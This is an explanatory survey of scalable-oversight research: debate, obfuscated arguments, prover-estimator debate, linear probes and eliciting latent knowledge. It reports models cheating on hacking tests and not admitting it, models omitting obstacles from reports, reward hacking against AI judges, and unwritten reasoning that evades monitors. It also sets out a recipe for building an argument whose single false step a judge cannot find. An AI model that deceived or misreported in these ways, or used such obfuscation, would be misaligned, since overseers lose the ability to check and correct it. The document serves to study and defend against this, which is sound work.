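# Reading a model's internals to find flaws it knows about but no one can check

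## Background: arguments, judges and a model's internal states

A language model produces text through a long series of numerical calculations, which whoever runs the model can record. AI safety researchers are asking whether they can use these records to tell when a model knows of a flaw in its own argument or action that nobody can show to a person. The question arises from how developers train models. When people cannot check the work, training relies on someone's opinion of the output, so an answer with an unnoticed flaw earns the same reward as a sound one.

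### Reward from a judge

A model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In some tasks a program can score the answer, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call such a score ground truth, meaning that it does not depend on a judge's opinion or a detector's reading.

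Many useful tasks have no automatic way to check an answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) gives the examples of summarizing long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing trade-offs between values. For these tasks, a judge sets the reward. The judge is a person or, because human verdicts are slow and expensive, a second model used in a person's place.

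A model trained this way learns what the judge accepts, which can drift away from what is right. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this drift on competition-style mathematics, where they had the answers but withheld them from training. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged solutions from a stronger Gemini 2.5 model. The stronger model's reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell, a decline the researchers could see only because they had the answers. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which is usually called reward hacking.

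### How debate is meant to help

People can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. Some answers, however, have flaws too subtle for a human judge to detect alone, so the judge needs an argument that breaks the question into points they can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using competition to produce such arguments. Two models take turns making short statements, the judge picks a winner, and both models train to win.

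Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of dispute that two strong opponents think decisive, not a full list of considerations. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

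Another of their examples shows what an opponent must know to refute a lie. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the prime numbers below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but the debater must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The opponent names that half, the debater splits it again, and after about thirty rounds a single number remains, which the judge can test. The opponent has to know which half contains the error at every round, so knowing only that the total is wrong is not enough.

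Experiments so far give debate qualified support. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy on unseen problems rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The researchers had to cap the critic's length because an unrestricted critic won almost every round by writing more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles. Debate improved the verdicts in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. In the coding tasks, a good objection was concrete, such as an input on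 which the program fails, but some flaws can't be demonstrated this way.

### What an author may know about a flaw

Suppose someone drafting a nine-hundred-page bill puts a definition in an early chapter and an exemption in a late schedule. Together they free one company from a tax that the bill claims to impose on its whole industry. A legislator with a week to read the bill will probably miss the connection, and an opponent who suspects a trick has no obvious place to start looking. What the drafter could tell a reader depends on exactly what she knows, and the same is true of a model.

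She may know that the bill will fail without knowing why. For example, she may have seen a reliable forecast that the tax will raise nothing, while the explanatory notes contain an argument, in forty plausible steps, that it will raise billions. One step must be wrong, but she cannot tell which. An *unlocated flaw* is one like this, where the model knows that the conclusion is false but not which step fails. In trials with human debaters, described in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often deliberately produce an "obfuscated argument", whose error neither side can find. Reading the model's internals could reveal that the model rejects its own conclusion. That would be reason enough to withhold reward, but it would not repair the argument, because the model has not worked out where the error is.

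Or she may know which exemption causes the problem, but understanding why takes twenty years of tax practice, which no legislator has. This is an *undemonstrable flaw*, where the model knows which step fails but cannot prove it to the judge. Barnes and Christiano expect this to be common among experts, who are often justified in their confidence but unable to write down an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Reading the model's internals could identify the failing step, so that the judge could discount it or send it to a specialist, but the judge would still have to take the reading on trust. Unlocated and undemonstrable flaws together make up the *known but unverifiable flaws* that the methods below mainly address.

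*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) was an early attempt to measure the gap between the flaws a model can recognize and the flaws it can state. It compared two ways of choosing the best of several answers from a model, either by the model's own score for each answer or by how serious a flaw the model could state in it. If the scores lead to better choices, the model can recognize flaws that it cannot put into words. On three simple tasks, including addition and alphabetizing, the stated flaws led to better choices. This is weak evidence against a gap, because a human checked the stated flaws but not the scores.

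The typist has no opinion about the bill, but she makes more typing errors in passages that the drafters rewrote in haste, and those passages contain more legal mistakes. Her errors therefore predict the flaws although she knows nothing about them. A model can similarly have an *error signal without belief*. It has no view on whether there is a flaw, but its internal states vary with difficulty, odd wording or topic, which are correlated with error. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations, meaning unsupported statements, from the internal states of a model that reads text written by another model, so a signal that predicts errors need not measure what the author knows. Such a signal could still be useful for sending doubtful answers to review, but it cannot show that the author was hiding anything, and it may fail on a new subject where difficulty and error are no longer correlated.

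### Hidden states and the linear probe

A model processes text in small units called tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, called a hidden state or activation. In the models that *Grounding Probes* examines, each list has 2,048 numbers at 3 billion parameters and 5,120 at 14 billion. The numbers have no labels, so a researcher has to find out what, if anything, a pattern among them means.

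The commonest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the hidden states. A linear probe does this with one formula:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total, w·h + b, into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability p that, say, a statement is false. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82.

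To find w and b, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, run the model on them and save the hidden states. The model itself stays frozen. Each statement has a label y, here 1 for false and 0 for true, and the fitting procedure adjusts w and b to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A confident mistake produces a large loss. With p = 0.82, the loss is 0.20 if the statement is false and 1.70 if it is true. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on large weights, a common precaution against fitting chance patterns in the sample. One of the probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) sets w to the difference between the average hidden states of deceptive and honest answers, with no fitting. The best layer to read is rarely obvious in advance. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits a separate probe at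 each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

Probes are kept simple on purpose. *Grounding Probes* explains that a linear probe can pick up only what the hidden states already encode in a simple form. A larger classifier might work out the answer by itself, so its success would be weak evidence about the model. Probes also need to be tested on fresh material. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trains on 5,000 statements and tests on another 5,000, leaving whole topics out of training so that the probe cannot succeed by memorizing words.

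Even a probe that passes such a test shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the hidden state along the direction w and watching the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines a small network whose running estimate of a hidden variable earlier researchers had decoded almost perfectly, but without running that second test. Training a probe also requires labels, which don't exist for arguments that nobody can check. Researchers therefore have to train on easier cases and hope that the probe also works on these arguments, an assumption known as easy-to-hard generalization.

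### Scoring a detector

Most studies grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a probe gives three flawed arguments the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound ones 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each flawed argument with each sound one gives six pairs. The flawed argument scores higher in all but one of them (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

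The measure depends only on how a detector ranks arguments, so a detector with a high value can still raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 arguments are flawed, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will raise about 59 alarms, of which 9 are real.

### Probing, eliciting and auditing

Probing trains a classifier on a model's hidden states to predict one chosen property, such as whether a solution is wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the wider problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the trainer cannot check the report. The main concern is that the reporting component may give the answer a human evaluator would believe instead of the one the model represents as true. An audit investigates a whole model for hidden aims or faults. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, place audits before release and distinguish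 them from monitoring a model in use or investigating an incident afterwards.

### Why not ask the model?

Asking the model would take far less work than any of these. But training shapes the model's reply just as it shapes its other outputs, and Barnes and Christiano point out that where there is no ground truth, almost any incentive scheme will favour what sounds plausible to supervisors over what the model believes.

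Recent tests support these arguments. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models hacking exercises with explicit rules, and every model attempted to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates from 7.8% of 475 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When testers later asked the models what they had done, they did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules, so some of these answers may not be concealment. A clearer case comes from OpenAI's own safety documentation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when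 reporting on their work.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor might look there for doubts that the answer omits. In the hacking exercises, however, the written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Models also depend less and less on written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models had been about 6 minutes. In June, *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) had put the best model at just over 3 minutes of human time on a much broader set of tasks, with a median forecast of 25 minutes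 for 2030. The two measures are not directly comparable, but both point towards models doing more without written reasoning.

When a model notices a flaw while reasoning without written steps, the flaw may not appear in its text, so the place to look for it is the model's hidden states. Models will probably do more of this unwritten reasoning in the future. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, which is what the first stage of training is meant to improve.

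## Theory: what the author of an uncheckable argument knows about its flaw

Even a perfect detector could report only what the model knows, and the model does not know which step fails when a flaw is unlocated. Debates between people suggest how such flaws arise, and a short construction in logic shows why even the argument's author cannot find them.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano had people play the part of the models. Debaters who knew a good deal of physics argued over problems in front of judges who knew little. One problem was about what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. Others involved a circular train track and a ball on a string. The researchers hired the judges online, found that many paid little attention, and began to screen them. A judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly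 and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Those who passed could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

In the first debates, both sides wrote whatever they liked, and a dishonest debater could escape by being evasive. Barnes explained in an April 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that when the honest debater pointed to a real flaw, the other side could pretend the criticism was about something else. The researchers therefore imposed a structure. In each round, the debaters supported their answers with smaller questions and answers, and the debate then moved on to one disputed point. Whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater could give up a small part of its score to choose the next point, which was worth doing only if there was a real mistake to reach.

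Dishonest debaters also used ambiguity to avoid refutation. In the iceberg debates, they sometimes used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone and sometimes the ice with the air bubble inside it, depending on which suited their argument. The researchers responded by asking a teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the phrase appeared, what it meant. When the debater is a model, an experimenter can question a saved copy of it instead.

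One tactic still worked under all these rules. The dishonest debater built a large tree of claims, nearly all of them true, in which the claims on each level were meant to establish the one above. The honest debater knew enough physics to be sure that the final answer was wrong, but at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake. They could truthfully object only that every step had a small chance of being false. One reader of the results remarked that the honest debater in the ball-on-a-string debate had spread doubt evenly over the components, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

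This objection is too weak to win, because a dishonest debater can raise it against a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest trees for comparison. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in, and the largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics.

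An expert who reaches an answer by another route can be sure of it without seeing the flaw in an argument for a different answer. For example, solving a mechanics problem by conservation of energy doesn't show which line of a long argument about forces is wrong. The expert may still suspect the argument. Barnes told Filan that an argument about forces can look fishy to her when energy would have been simpler, though she would have no such sense in quantum physics. Such a suspicion comes from having seen many problems, and a debater has no good way to justify it to a judge.

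A model's knowledge may often be like this. Barnes gives the example of a rule of thumb that a model has kept because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to claim that the rule worked well on each half of the training data, and invite its opponent to challenge one of these two claims. Neither side would remember the data well enough to argue about either claim.

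The experiments are weak evidence of how often the tactic works. Barnes said in the same interview that the team had not robustly shown that a practised debater could generally produce such arguments. They had written several and judged informally that it was possible. No one had systematically given the transcripts to other physicists to see whether they could find the flaw.

### A number that is hard to factor

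Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any factors, and neither is able to find them. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can establish that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and adds a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X, chosen so that each of these claims seems about equally likely:

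1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could reliably say, for any X, whether the number has a factor below X could factor it, because each answer would halve the range and about a thousand answers would identify the smaller prime. In the prime-counting example of Irving and colleagues, by contrast, the opponent could count the primes in each half of the range, so it always knew which half to attack.

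The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the proof of the primality test contains a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will almost certainly find no mistake.

Barnes and Christiano admit that the example probably would not defeat debate, because the two arguments look very different. A mistake in the proof of the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence that the proof is sound. The honest debater might be able to explain this to the judge, and judges could learn to reject arguments that depend on a search nobody can carry out. The physics arguments worried the researchers more because they had no such visible difference. Mathematicians, too, have sometimes accepted a wrong proof for years.

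### Building an argument with one false step

The same write-up contains a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose the author wants to defend a statement F that it knows is false. It picks another statement, A, that it thinks is equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims. In these claims, the arrow means "if … then", and an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

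- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If both claims were true, F would follow. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, claim 2 is false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, claim 1 is false. The author cannot say which claim is false, because it does not know whether A is true.

The author then defends each claim with two more. For claim 1 it picks a new even-odds statement B, and for claim 2 another, C:

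- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Both splits follow one pattern. When the claim being split is true, both of its parts are true, because an if-then statement with a true second part cannot be false. When the claim is false, exactly one part is false. Suppose A, in claim 1, is false. If B is true, then 1.1 is false. If B is false, then 1.1 is true, and 1.2 is false because its first part is true and its second part is false. The formulas look clumsy because they are built to avoid adding errors. If the author had split A into B and B ⇒ A, a false B would have added a second error to the argument even when A was true.

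| Is A true? | The statement that decides | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | 2.1 |
| Yes | C is false | 2.2 |
| No | B is true | 1.1 |
| No | B is false | 1.2 |

The author gives each row a probability of one in four. It can repeat the split any number of times. Each round doubles the number of claims at the bottom of the tree, its leaves, while exactly one stays false. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 20/1,024 chance of finding the false one, about 2%, and would have to check 512 for an even chance. An opponent who follows the argument down and guesses at each of the ten forks reaches the false leaf in one of every 1,024 debates on average. The author's confidence that any given leaf is true is 1 − 1/1,024, about 99.9%.

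In ordinary language the recipe is looser. The author picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and should sound like something an honest debater would say. The author argues for it and repeats the process until it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove what it wants.

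In both versions, the tactic protects the author only if it chooses statements whose truth it cannot determine. If it knew that A was false, an opponent with the same knowledge would know too, and would attack claim 1 at once.

### What a perfect reading would show

The consequences for reading a model's internals are inferred from this construction, not from an experiment. Suppose a researcher could read exactly how likely the author thinks each statement is to be true. The researcher would see that the author thinks F is false, so the judge could withhold the reward. But the reading would be 99.9% for each of the 1,024 leaves, so ranking them by the author's doubt would give a random order, with an AUROC of 0.5 for picking out the false leaf. A better instrument would not help find that leaf, because the author doesn't know which one it is.

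A detector therefore has to look at what the author believes about the conclusion. If it only flagged steps that the author seriously doubted, it would flag none of the 1,024 leaves. It also couldn't distinguish the argument from a long honest one, whose author might be 99.9% sure of each step too. The two authors differ in what they think of the conclusion, which a judge can't see from the arguments alone.

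The author does know that the steps cannot all be true. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, an honest debater might similarly know that two claims could not both be true without knowing which was false. Giving each claim a probability of 50% leaves that knowledge out, so Barnes and Christiano let debaters answer conditionally, giving the first claim 50% and the second 0% if the first is true. In the large argument, the author would give any leaf a probability of zero on the assumption that the other 1,023 are true. A probe that scores one step at a time would miss this conflict. A method that could read such conditional beliefs would show it, but would still not show which step to remove.

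The model's internals may contain only uncertainty about F, without even a verdict. The recipe begins with an answer that the author needs to defend and that "may or may not be true", so a model rewarded for winning could follow it without ever forming a view on F. If the model does have a view, the researcher also has to be sure of reading the model's own belief and not its representation of what an evaluator would believe, which is the central difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

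The author of an argument sometimes knows where its hidden flaw is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. Legislators voted for these laws without noticing a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. Moses knew which phrases mattered, but an equally skilled rival drafter could have found them too, and debate is designed to supply such a rival. Debate is harder when neither the author nor the rival knows where the flaw is.

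### The two-oracle model

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe that case using an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Their first model has a single oracle, which stands for human judgment. One debater writes out its whole computation, including its predictions of what a person would answer at each point. The other picks a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The judge answers one question however long the computation is, and the honest debater does little more work than the task requires.

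This works only if the debater can write everything out in steps that a person could judge, and a model's shortcuts may make that impossible. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 quick steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument would then have a million steps. Brown-Cohen and Irving represent this situation by adding a second oracle, which stands for the debaters' own heuristics. It can answer every question the human oracle can, and some the human oracle can't. Either oracle may return "I don't know".

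A shorter debate seems possible with two oracles. The first debater writes only the 1,000 quick steps. The opponent picks one, the first debater expands it into its 1,000 human-sized steps, the opponent picks one of those, and the judge checks that step. The debaters write about 2,000 steps instead of a million. If the model's shortcuts rest on further shortcuts, the debaters can repeat the process at each level and save even more steps.

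The shorter debate fails when the debaters' oracle returns "I don't know". A dishonest debater can break the problem into questions that neither side can answer and make up the answers so that exactly one is wrong. The opponent can't tell which one and must check them all, which removes the advantage of the shorter debate. For example, suppose N is the product of two primes. The debater divides the numbers up to N into many intervals and claims that none contains a prime factor of N. At most two of these claims are false, and finding them means factoring N.

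Brown-Cohen and Irving considered exposing the bluff with what they call a trapdoor, a question whose answer the opponent already knows. The opponent secretly picks two primes and gives their product to a fresh copy of the first debater. If the copy claims to know which intervals are free of factors, the opponent can use the primes to prove it wrong. For trapdoors to work in general, the opponent must be able to make questions of the relevant kind together with their answers, and the copy must be unable to tell these questions from real ones.

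Both conditions can fail. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, making a question along with its answer is as hard as solving one. A commenter pointed out that the fresh copy could also say it doesn't know. The reply was that this answer would count against the debater only if the two questions were equally hard, and that nobody knew how to state this requirement in a useful form.

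The trapdoor was meant to test whether the debater would know of a flaw if there were one. A researcher might also try to read this from the debater's internals. That would help an honest debater with a long argument, who needs to convince the judge that the lack of objections is evidence against a flaw. This too is an inference, and it would be harder than probing for a verdict, because the probe would have to measure the debater's ability to detect a flaw rather than its belief about whether there is one.

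### Prover-estimator debate

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks the sub-claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and states whether the probability is too high or too low. That sub-claim becomes the subject of the next round. The estimator therefore doesn't have to choose where to attack, as the opponent did in earlier forms of debate. It only has to express a reasonable degree of doubt.

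In the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover's reward for that round is

s × (t − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and s is +1 if the prover called the probability too low and −1 if it called it too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar formula, but in place of the judge's decision they compare the estimator's probability for a claim with its new probabilities for the parts of that claim. The prover also receives an initial reward that depends on how far the estimator agrees with its first answer.

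The 1,024-leaf argument illustrates this if the whole tree is collapsed into one round. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false and that one leaf is wrong, so it gives each leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024. These estimates are consistent with a false conclusion because the protocol also lets the estimator state how the sub-claims depend on one another, and so it can say that exactly one is false. To gain reward, the prover must find a leaf on which the estimator is wrong in a direction the prover can predict. If the prover, as the argument's author, knows that there is an error but not where it is, its average reward is zero whichever leaf it picks and whichever direction it names.

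This has a drawback when the prover is honest. Suppose that all 1,024 leaves are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest estimator can deny the conclusion and again give each leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024. The estimator's lie about the conclusion is large, but its error on each leaf is tiny, so the honest prover earns only 1/1,024 for correctly calling one of these probabilities too low.

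Brown-Cohen and Irving exclude such arguments with a condition they call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. When the conclusion needs all q sub-claims to be true, ρ equals q. A majority vote is much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. Reversing the answer would require changing the results of a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies. A dishonest estimator would therefore have to be wrong by a quarter, on average, about each favourable study, which is a large enough error for the prover to exploit. In this example ρ is 4, regardless of the number of studies.

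The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. A dishonest prover gains nothing on average from an unstable argument, so training does not teach it to use one. An honest prover gains almost nothing from one either, so the protocol fails to reward a true conclusion that has no stable argument. A coding model, for example, could not rely on an argument that fails if any single step is wrong. It would have to supply enough tests that the code would probably still be correct even if a few of them proved little.

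Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, report that the main theorem of an earlier version contained an error caused by the definition of stability. The definition above is the corrected one. The theorem now guarantees that for every prover there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and can hold the prover to a small average reward. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The number of sub-claims per round has to stay small, because the computation grows very fast as it increases. The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but it builds one with a procedure that nobody could run, because the procedure uses the true answers, so training would still have to find a good estimator.

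The theorem also assumes that the two models have the same knowledge. When a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not, Irving replied that the method needs some guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows. Without it, a prover that knew the false leaf in the simplified example would pick it, call the estimator's probability too high and collect a reward of 0.999. Irving suggested that two similar models could satisfy the requirement if the estimator had access to the prover's thoughts or its context. A reliable reading of the prover's internals might thus support the protocol instead of replacing it.

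### Barnes's reply

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She wrote in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original write-up. She had always seen the problem as how to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol that rewards neither kind prevents deception but also excludes the honest arguments. She reads the stability condition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps.

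She also doubted that a better protocol would recover everything a model knows. A model may know things for which no human-understandable argument exists, so the debaters would have nothing to break into parts. She cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing sentences paired with their translations, to show that a model may lack a compact and stable argument for what it knows. It may translate a phrase correctly and have no reason to give except its experience of a vast amount of text.

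Jacob Pfau disagreed about how much had changed. He thought most people who knew of the problem had not realized that it only prevents debate from rewarding some true answers, so the result should be news to them. He also expected models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to looser ones, so he thought the practical questions were how much reliability debate adds and what resources it takes.

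Barnes sees two reasons the problem might be rarer than she had feared. Under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized, her recipe may not work for arbitrary claims. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, since they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge can tell that it is independent. Irving agreed that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

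Barnes is right about the original examples, as the calculation for 1,024 true leaves shows. Her objection also implies that reading the author's verdict from its internals could help most by recovering honest arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects, since the protocol already keeps dishonest authors from being rewarded. This use is more demanding because a reading that wrongly grants a reward brings back the original problem of rewarding dishonest arguments, while one that wrongly withholds a reward only loses a good answer.

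### Can a cleverer protocol avoid the limit?

Two papers from October 2026 bear on whether stability is a weakness of one protocol or a general limit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits its claim into sub-claims and states which are true. The second debater can win at once by showing that the split is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. It does not need to know which sub-claim is false.

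If each split has sensitivity at most ρ and the argument has d levels, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For example, an argument with three levels of majority votes, each among 99 sub-claims, has about 970,000 leaves. If ρ is 4, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 runs would catch it 99% of the time. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, which improves on prover-estimator debate.

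Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns the truth only by asking the judge about individual steps. When a conclusion needs both parts of every split to be true, ρ is 2, and ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Any checker that is right at least 90% of the time would then need to ask the judge roughly 820 questions about the 1,024 leaves, even if it sees the whole argument and can question the author freely. So for arguments like the one above, a cleverer form of debate will still require the judge to check most of the steps.

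The proof assumes that the author's replies carry no information about the steps that the judge has not yet checked. A trustworthy reading of whether the author believes its conclusion would provide such information, so the limit does not apply to it, though this is again an inference. Li and colleagues discuss a different way around the limit, which is to look inside the human judge instead of treating the judge as a black box, but they think it implausible that known methods could do this.

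The other paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that one of the models argues for the truth. In its method, the checker saves the model's state, asks a question, rewinds the model to the saved state and asks another. The model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first, because after the rewind it has no record of the first question. Barnes and Christiano use the same idea when they propose asking a saved copy of a model what it meant by an earlier statement. Rewinding fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker does not rewind.

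In one test, the checker needed to look up a median of only 80 out of 67 million votes. The task was to decide by majority which digit an image showed, and each vote came from a small classifier that saw only six pixels. But the method requires that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, and in this test about 30% of the votes could change without affecting the majority. The number of lookups grows as the fraction of wrong answers that the result can tolerate shrinks. In the 1,024-leaf argument, a single wrong leaf changes the result, so the checker would have to look at essentially all of them. Rewinding therefore doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. It also uses the model's internal state only as a place to restart from, so nobody has to interpret what the state contains.

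## Theory: telling a model's own belief from its picture of the evaluator's belief

A tool built to read a model's own belief might instead read the model's prediction of what the judge will believe. The two usually agree, so the tool could still pass every test that people can set. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example involves a camera, but the same problem applies to arguments.

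### The SmartVault

The example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its sensors and machinery are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's main part is a predictor, a network that takes the opening of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system runs many proposed sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

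Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of the room in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. More cameras would help only until the system found actions that faked the view from every camera. But the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask it whether the diamond is still in the room.

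The questions go to a *reporter*, an added component that reads the predictor's hidden states and answers in ordinary language. To train it, people need situations where they know what happened. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious on the video, and reward the reporter for answers that match their own. They then rely again on easy-to-hard generalization, hoping that the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger system does things that nobody can follow.

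At least two reporters would match those answers perfectly. Christiano and colleagues describe them by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with probabilities that link each variable to the ones it depends on. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is. The *direct translator* searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and gives its location in the person's terms. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

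When people can tell what happened, the two reporters give the same answer, so they have the same loss and the training data cannot favour either. If a thief swaps the diamond unnoticed, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If training produces the human simulator, asking it questions adds nothing, and the system still gains by fooling the camera.

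Labelling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage in training, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not. A reporter that learns from 10,000 examples needs an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, and one that needs a billion examples can tolerate only about one error in a billion. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing only answers clearly worse than some alternative, and having AI critics point out labels that might be wrong. They assume perfect labels for most of their analysis, because the two reporters score equally well even then.

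### The same two answers about an argument

The direct translator reports whether an argument is flawed, and the human simulator reports whether the evaluator would find a flaw in it. The evaluator is whoever supplies the labels, such as the judge of a debate. The table assumes that the evaluator never objects to a sound argument.

| Argument | Is it flawed? | Would the evaluator find a flaw? | Can people label it? |
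|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-line proof with no mistake | No | No | Yes |
| A ten-line proof that divides by zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A long solution with a wrong result, when the evaluator has the right result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 1,024-step argument for a false conclusion, when nobody has the right answer | Yes | No | No |

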